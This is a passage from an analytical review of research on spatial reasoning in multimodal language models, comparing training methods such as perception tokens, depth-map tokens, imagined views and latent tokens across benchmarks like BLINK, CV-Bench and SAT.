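In their other experiment, which bears more directly on SAT, they trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions written with the templates of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so almost all of the apparent spatial learning was possible without seeing the video. SAT's training questions and simulated test questions also come from one generator, so a good deal of the rise to 87.7% could likewise have been possible without seeing the images.

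The transfer to real photographs is harder to explain in this way. BLINK's depth questions refer to marked points and don't name the objects, so a model can't answer them by knowing that books are usually near. LLaVA-1.5-13B still gained 20 points on them, so it must have used the images, even if it learned only a crude rule such as choosing the lower point. The CV-Bench gain is weaker evidence of this, because those questions name objects and SAT's static questions closely resemble them. Running the trained model without images would show how much of the gain depends on them.

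Brown and colleagues also report a test close to the control missing from the caption experiment on MMMU. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with neither image nor caption, while the text-only model had scored 47.2% with captions. The models differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the captions may have helped much less than Xingyu Fu and colleagues supposed.

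### How newer models score

Models have improved a great deal on SAT's 150 real-image questions. Liu and colleagues put GPT-4o at about 60%, Claude Sonnet 4 at 75.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.3% and GPT-5 at 80.1%. GPT-5 scored lowest on perspective taking, at 72.7%. *3D-Belief* (2026) reports 85.3% for Gemini 3.0, and 88.7% when a second system generates extra views of the scene. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Memory Agent*, report between 77.3% and 83.7% for four open Qwen models. With so few questions, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about six points, so these results can't rank the leading models, though all of them score far above chance.

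The smallest of the Qwen models has 9 billion parameters, fewer than LLaVA-1.5-13B, so size alone can't explain the improvement. Better encoders, longer reasoning and more spatial training data could all have contributed, and SAT's questions are public. On CV-Bench, *Anvil* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 92.0%, compared with 75.6% for LLaVA after SAT training.

Other dynamic tests remain difficult. On *DSI-Bench* (2025), which asks about movement in videos, GPT-5 scored 40.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 46.0%, where chance is 25%. When a model had to be right on at least three altered versions of the same video, the scores fell to 22.4% and 26.1%. In *SpatialCLI* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only about 50% to 60% on questions about camera motion.

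### Data, encoder or language model

Ray and colleagues doubt that training data fully explains models' difficulty with camera motion, and suggest that the vision encoder may also be at fault. Encoders learn to recognise an object wherever it appears in the frame, so a small camera movement may barely change the numbers they produce. The language model would then receive nearly identical inputs for the two images and have no basis for inferring the movement. They also found that training the encoder was critical to SAT's gains, while training more of the language model's parameters added little. The pattern of shared mistakes on BLINK also suggested a problem with the encoder.

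Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Hidden in plain sight*. (The first author is Stephanie Fu, not the Xingyu Fu of BLINK.) On six visual tasks, including depth and matching points, they compared the answers of open multimodal models with answers read directly from the models' own encoders. The encoders did much better, while the full models often fell close to chance. The visual information was still present at every layer of the language model, and tuning the prompt helped only a little. When they fine-tuned the encoder, the adapter and the language model separately, fine-tuning the language model improved results the most. They conclude that the language model fails to use visual information it already has, and falls back on the answers it would favour without the image.

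Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, support this view with a different method. They masked parts of the image to highlight the regions the model's deeper layers already attended to. This improved accuracy in four model families without any training.

The two accounts may both be right about different tasks. An encoder can capture depth well in a single image and still miss a slight shift between two images. But the encoder can't be a fixed limit even for camera motion, since an open model that Cai and colleagues trained learned BLINK's version of the task. The data explanation is also compatible with the findings of *Hidden in plain sight*. A language model gets little practice using depth information if few of its training questions require it, and fine-tuning provides that practice.

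None of these explanations covers the step that sets dynamic questions apart, working out what follows from a movement. *Spatial Harness* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) isolated this step using MindCube, a benchmark with questions such as what lies behind an observer after a turn. Qwen3.5-27B scored 52.7% from the images alone. With the true position and heading of every object and camera as well, it scored 71.8%. When it could use the same information in a physics engine to make the turn and look at the result, it scored 98.3%. Another model, Kimi K2.5, scored 50.7%, 81.3% and 94.1% under the same three conditions, while GPT-5.4-mini gained almost nothing from the positions alone. A model can therefore fail a perspective question like the one about the lamp even when it is given the lamp's exact position.

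## Perception Tokens: reasoning with depth maps and boxes instead of words

Krishna's remedy is based on the idea that words are poorly suited to some visual reasoning. More training data may teach a model to judge depth, but on this view the model would do better if it could also work from a depth map, much as a person works from a sketch. A fair test would train the same model in at least three ways: to answer immediately, to reason in words first, and to produce something visual first. If the visual method beats only an untrained model, the gain may come from the extra training rather than the visual step.

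### Drawing with tools

The first version of the remedy, Visual Sketchpad, required no training. It lets a model write code that calls vision tools and draws on the image. Yushi Hu, Krishna and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2024. In his slides, Krishna reports large improvements on several benchmarks, including BLINK tasks. Human reviewers judged GPT-4o's use of the tools valid in 92.8% of cases, and most of the remaining errors came from the tools rather than its plans.

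Krishna lists two drawbacks. The model has to write code and run several tools for every question, which causes delay. Errors also accumulate, because the program or any of the tools can be wrong.

Tests by Bigverdi and colleagues suggest that the second drawback can be large. GPT-4 Turbo answered 57.5% of BLINK's counting questions correctly by itself, but only 26.7% when it relied on boxes from an object detector. Depth maps from Depth Anything raised its score on BLINK's two-point depth questions from 58.1% to 70.2%. On a harder version with five points, the depth maps lowered its score from 32.2% to 26.6%, apparently because the model couldn't read them well enough.

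### Teaching a model to write a depth map

Bigverdi and colleagues introduced AURORA, a training method that teaches the model to produce depth maps itself, without outside tools. A language model can only output tokens, so the first step is to turn depth maps into tokens.

The researchers ran Depth Anything on about 20,000 photographs and trained a compression network (a VQVAE) on the resulting depth maps. The network reduces a map of 320 by 320 pixels to a 10 by 10 grid and assigns each cell the closest of 128 learned codes. A decoder can turn the resulting 100 codes back into a map. The compression loses little that matters here, since a program that reads depths from the rebuilt maps picks the nearest marked point about 96% of the time.

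The next step is to expand the vocabulary. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-13B, which starts with 32,000 tokens. They added one token for each code and two to mark the start and end of a depth map. The model has to learn how to use these new tokens during training.

The model then learns to generate, from a photograph, the 100 codes that represent the specialist's depth map, a process called distillation. At each position, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right code. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 3.0 when p is 0.05, so training pushes the model towards the specialist's output. Adding a penalty for errors in the decoded map made no clear difference.

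Finally, the model learns to answer from the map, using 500 images with two to five marked points. It sees each image twice, once with a worked chain of thought and once with only the answer. Easier tasks come first. The first of ten rounds contains only depth maps, the second mixes 18,000 depth maps with 2,000 question examples, and the last reverses those proportions. (The paper also gives a general formula, in which a task of difficulty d has the weight exp(−d/τ) and τ falls during training. As printed, it would increasingly favour the easiest tasks, which is the opposite of the schedule they describe.)

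One training example shows how the reasoning should work. The image is 336 pixels on a side, with point A at (244, 12) and point B at (84, 183). The model writes these coordinates in ordinary text, then the 100 depth tokens, and concludes that B is closer because it has the higher value on the depth map.

Each cell of the grid covers 33.6 pixels of this image. If the codes run row by row, A is in the eighth cell of the first row and B is in the third cell of the sixth, so the model has to compare the 8th token with the 53rd. The numbers in the tokens' names are only labels, so code 65 need not be nearer than code 20. The model never reads a depth value, although its written answer refers to one, so it has to learn from examples what each code implies about distance.

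### Results on relative depth

Bigverdi and colleagues tested the model on BLINK's 124 two-point questions and on HardBLINK. They made HardBLINK's three harder sets by marking more points on the same images, and put the new points at mid-height so that a model could not succeed by choosing the lowest one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points | Average |
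|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 32.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, untrained | 54.0 | 35.5 | 37.9 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA, answer-only training | 68.5 | 58.9 | 52.4 | 41.1 | 55.2 |
| LLaVA, AURORA | 64.5 | 66.9 | 60.5 | 54.8 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4o | 53.2 | 58.9 | 50.0 | 36.3 | 49.6 |

The gain of "over +6% on BLINK" reported in the abstract is an average over all four sets. On BLINK's own questions, AURORA did four percentage points worse than answer-only training, a difference of only five questions that may be chance. On the five-point set, AURORA got 17 more questions right.

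The harder sets may slightly favour AURORA. Bigverdi and colleagues used Depth Anything's maps to place the points in those sets and, it seems, to decide which point was nearest. AURORA had learned to imitate Depth Anything's maps on 20,000 photographs. Only the two-point set, where AURORA did not lead, has answers from people.

AURORA also had more training data. It saw 20,000 depth maps in addition to the 500 labelled images used to train the answer-only model. In *Ablate-to-Validate*, Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna (2026) compared the methods more fairly by giving both the same 19,279 images. Over the three harder sets, LLaVA-13B scored 76.7% with answer-only training and 77.7% with depth tokens, a difference of four questions out of 372. Most of its original advantage from depth tokens therefore disappeared once the answer-only version had enough examples. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a newer and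 smaller model, still did much better with depth tokens, scoring 71.2% compared with 58.9% for answer-only training. On LLaVA-OneVision, a newer LLaVA model, Bigverdi and colleagues had found a small advantage, with AURORA averaging 63.9% and answer-only training 62.1%.

Some of AURORA's gain also comes from the coordinates in its chain of thought, which are written in ordinary text. When Bigverdi and colleagues removed the coordinates and kept the depth map, the average on the harder sets fell from 60.7% to 54.3%. Answer-only training averaged 50.8%. They did not test coordinates without a depth map, so the map's own contribution is uncertain.

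### Whether the model uses its depth map

Bigverdi and colleagues also decoded the depth maps that AURORA generated and used a program to read the depth at each marked point. On the two-point questions, answers based on these readings were right 91.9% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 64.5% of the time. On the five-point questions, the figures were 75.8% and 54.8%. So the model often gave a wrong answer even though the depth map it had just generated contained the right one.

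As in BLINK's comparison with specialist models, the program was given the exact locations of the points, so some of the model's errors may have come from misplacing them. Still, Bigverdi and colleagues kept the vision encoder frozen, so much of the depth information in the decoded maps must already have been in the encoder's output. That agrees with the finding in *Hidden in plain sight* that language models leave visual information unused.

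Zhang and colleagues tested the use of the map directly. They replaced the depth tokens just before the model read them and left everything else unchanged. These are the average scores on the three harder sets:

| Depth tokens the model reads | LLaVA-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 77.7 | 71.2 |
| Correct ones | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| One code repeated | 73.7 | 58.9 |
| Random codes | 68.8 | 51.3 |

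Qwen clearly uses the map, because a better map leads to better answers. The evidence is weaker for LLaVA. Random tokens lowered its score by nine points, but correct ones raised it by only one. The drop could mean that strange input disrupted the model, so an improvement from correct tokens is more convincing evidence that the model uses them.

Several other methods use continuous tokens, which are lists of numbers rather than codes from a fixed set. *Chain-of-Visual-Thought* (2025) reports that such tokens improved results on CV-Bench by 5.5% overall and by 14.0% on its depth questions. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced that model's tokens with random numbers of a similar average and spread, its score on CV-Bench's 3D questions fell only from 80.8% to 79.2%. In their own depth experiments with continuous tokens, Qwen scored 68.6% with the tokens it generated and 67.2% with random ones,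 compared with 58.9% after training on answers alone. The tokens' content can't explain most of that gain. One possible cause is the written reasoning that accompanied the tokens in training, which included the points' coordinates.

### Counting with boxes

For counting, AURORA uses boxes instead of depth maps. Bigverdi and colleagues added 336 tokens, one for each pixel position along the side of a resized image. Four of these tokens give the corners of a box. When asked how many hats are in a picture, the model writes a box for each hat and then counts the boxes. It learned this from 5,000 images with boxes, 250 of which also came with counting questions.

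They also trained a second version to write the same boxes in ordinary numerals, such as "100" instead of a special token for position 100. Comparing the two versions helps show whether words are the problem.

| Training | CV-Bench | SEED-Bench | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 40.9 | 52.2 | 35.0 |
| Answer-only | 44.7 | 46.3 | 35.0 |
| Boxes in ordinary numerals | 52.2 | 50.6 | 38.3 |
| Boxes in perception tokens | 56.0 | 54.6 | 45.8 |

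The answer-only figure for BLINK is inferred from the reported gain of 10.8 points; one version of the paper's table lists an implausible 0.2.

Among the training methods, perception tokens did best on all three tests. But training with positions written as ordinary numerals produced about two thirds of the gain over answer-only training on CV-Bench, half on SEED-Bench and a third on BLINK. Much of the benefit therefore comes from locating each object before counting, which a model can do in text. The special tokens add to this, perhaps because one token for each position is easier to learn than a string of digits. GPT-4 Turbo, without this training, scored higher than AURORA on all three tests, with scores from 57.5% to 64.8%.

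### Picturing views that are not in the image

A depth map describes what is already in view. The successor to AURORA, *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, deals with questions that depend on a view the model has not been given. There are three tasks, each with its own kind of intermediate image:

- Perspective taking: left-or-right questions like those in Spatial Aptitude Training, plus some about whether an object would get closer or further away. The model pictures the view from the marked spot.
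- Path tracing: given a map of a room from above, what would a walker see on one side at the middle of a marked path? The model pictures the side view.
- Multiview counting: how many chairs are there in a room shown in several photographs, some of which show the same chair? The model pictures the room from above.

The researchers used BAGEL, an open model that can generate images as well as read them. It draws the missing view, adds the drawing to its input, and then answers. They trained it on 11,000 to 21,000 examples per task from simulated rooms and tested it on new questions from the same simulator. They also tested perspective taking on scans of real homes and path tracing on real floor views. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered without special training.

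| Model | Perspective | Path | Counting | Perspective, scanned homes | Path, real homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.8 | 60.2 | 53.5 | 69.3 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.0 | 42.3 | 56.9 | 51.3 | 83.2 |
| BAGEL, untrained | 40.3 | 29.9 | 35.4 | 62.7 | 42.7 |
| Answer-only training | 97.5 | 65.7 | 63.9 | 82.0 | 54.7 |
| Written chain of thought | 83.1 | 49.7 | 62.3 | 70.3 | 52.2 |
| Imagined images | 96.8 | 49.0 | 67.3 | 87.0 | 57.5 |
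| Half images, half answer-only | 97.8 | 66.7 | 62.3 | 87.7 | 58.6 |

Answer-only training produced the largest gain in the table, raising the perspective-taking score from 40.3% to 97.5%. A model can therefore learn this task, at least in the simulator, without writing or drawing any intermediate step, which weakens the case that visual intermediates are necessary. The result also makes the comparison with GPT-5 less impressive, since BAGEL was trained on the simulator and GPT-5 was not. On path tracing in real homes, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash remained more than 20 points ahead.

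Imagined images did best on multiview counting, with 67.3% against 63.9% for answer-only training. That is nine more correct answers out of 260, which could easily be chance. The paper also reports inconsistent figures, elsewhere giving 63.1% when the model draws its own image and 67.3% only when it receives the correct one. On those figures, the advantage disappears. The gain on scanned homes, from 82.0% to 87.0%, is more promising because it suggests that practice in drawing views helps a model handle unfamiliar surroundings, but with 300 questions it isn't conclusive either.

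Written chains of thought did worse than answer-only training on every test, by as much as 16 points. The researchers attribute this partly to a mismatch between language and spatial relations. However, GPT-5.1 wrote the chains used in training, and for perspective taking it was instructed not to use coordinates or angles, the most useful terms for that task. In the lamp example from Spatial Aptitude Training, a few coordinates and two lines of arithmetic are enough to find the answer. The experiment therefore shows only that descriptive prose made a poor intermediate step, not that language in general does. On simulated path tracing, imagined images did just as badly as prose.

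The path-tracing results show why. In the version that also supplies the views from both ends of the path, the model trained on images scored 50.4% when it drew the side view before answering and 61.1% when it skipped the drawing. With a correct side view, it scored 86.7%, above the human score of 80.3%. Bad drawings misled it, and the researchers conclude that the quality of the imagined image is the main bottleneck. But a correct side view shows the object the question is about, so the 86.7% measures how well the model recognizes the answer in a picture. A model trained only on answers scored 73.5% on the same questions, better than the image-trained model did with or without its own drawing.

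In earlier trials with less refined data, the team added AURORA-style codes for whole images to Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The model scored 55.0% on path tracing with the codes, 48.6% with answer-only training and 43.0% with written reasoning, even though the decoded pictures were badly degraded. Visual intermediates can therefore help on this task, though the benefit seems to depend on the model.

### Tokens that are neither words nor pictures

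*Mull-Tokens* (Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that intermediate steps be readable. Krishna is a co-author, and Arijit Ray also led the work on Spatial Aptitude Training. The model processes 20 extra tokens before it answers. In the first stage of training, it learns to use these tokens to represent the words and images in worked solutions. In the second, training depends only on the final answer, and what the tokens represent is unconstrained.

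Across four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 53.9% with Mull-Tokens, 50.9% with answer-only training, 50.5% with a mixture of written reasoning and image tokens, and 48.9% with written reasoning alone. The results varied widely by task. On BLINK's relative depth questions, written reasoning scored 74.2%, below Mull-Tokens at 83.1% and answer-only training at 87.1%. On the jigsaw questions, written reasoning scored 69.3%, above answer-only training at 58.7% but below Mull-Tokens at 74.0%.

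Other evidence suggests that verbal reasoning can help with visual tasks. On *PerceptionComp* (2026), a test of complex questions about videos, Gemini 2.5 Flash became steadily more accurate as its limit on thinking tokens rose from 1,024 to 8,192. Those questions require a model to keep track of several conditions in sequence, and written notes are better suited to that than to comparing two depths.

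When Zhang and colleagues replaced the Mull-Tokens with random ones, the score on BLINK barely changed (63.7% and 63.9%), and the score on Spatial Aptitude Training's real photographs stayed at 76.3%. The content of the tokens therefore seems to matter little when the model answers. The content did matter during training, because in Ray and colleagues' tests omitting the first stage lowered the BLINK score from 66.8% to 59.2%. Learning to represent images and words may improve the model in general, even if it doesn't later use the tokens as a scratchpad.

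### Depth tokens in robots

MolmoAct, a model from Krishna's group, applies AURORA's depth tokens to robot control. Given a photograph and an instruction such as "put the plate in the dishwasher", it first writes a depth map in tokens, then the gripper's path as a series of points on the image, and finally the movement. A user can inspect the planned path and correct it. According to Krishna's slides, MolmoAct outperformed a rival model, π0-FAST, by an average of 10% in task progress with one arm and 22.7% with two. These results show that a robot can work well with such intermediate steps, but the two models differ in much more than depth tokens. Measuring what the tokens contribute would require comparing MolmoAct with a version trained without them.
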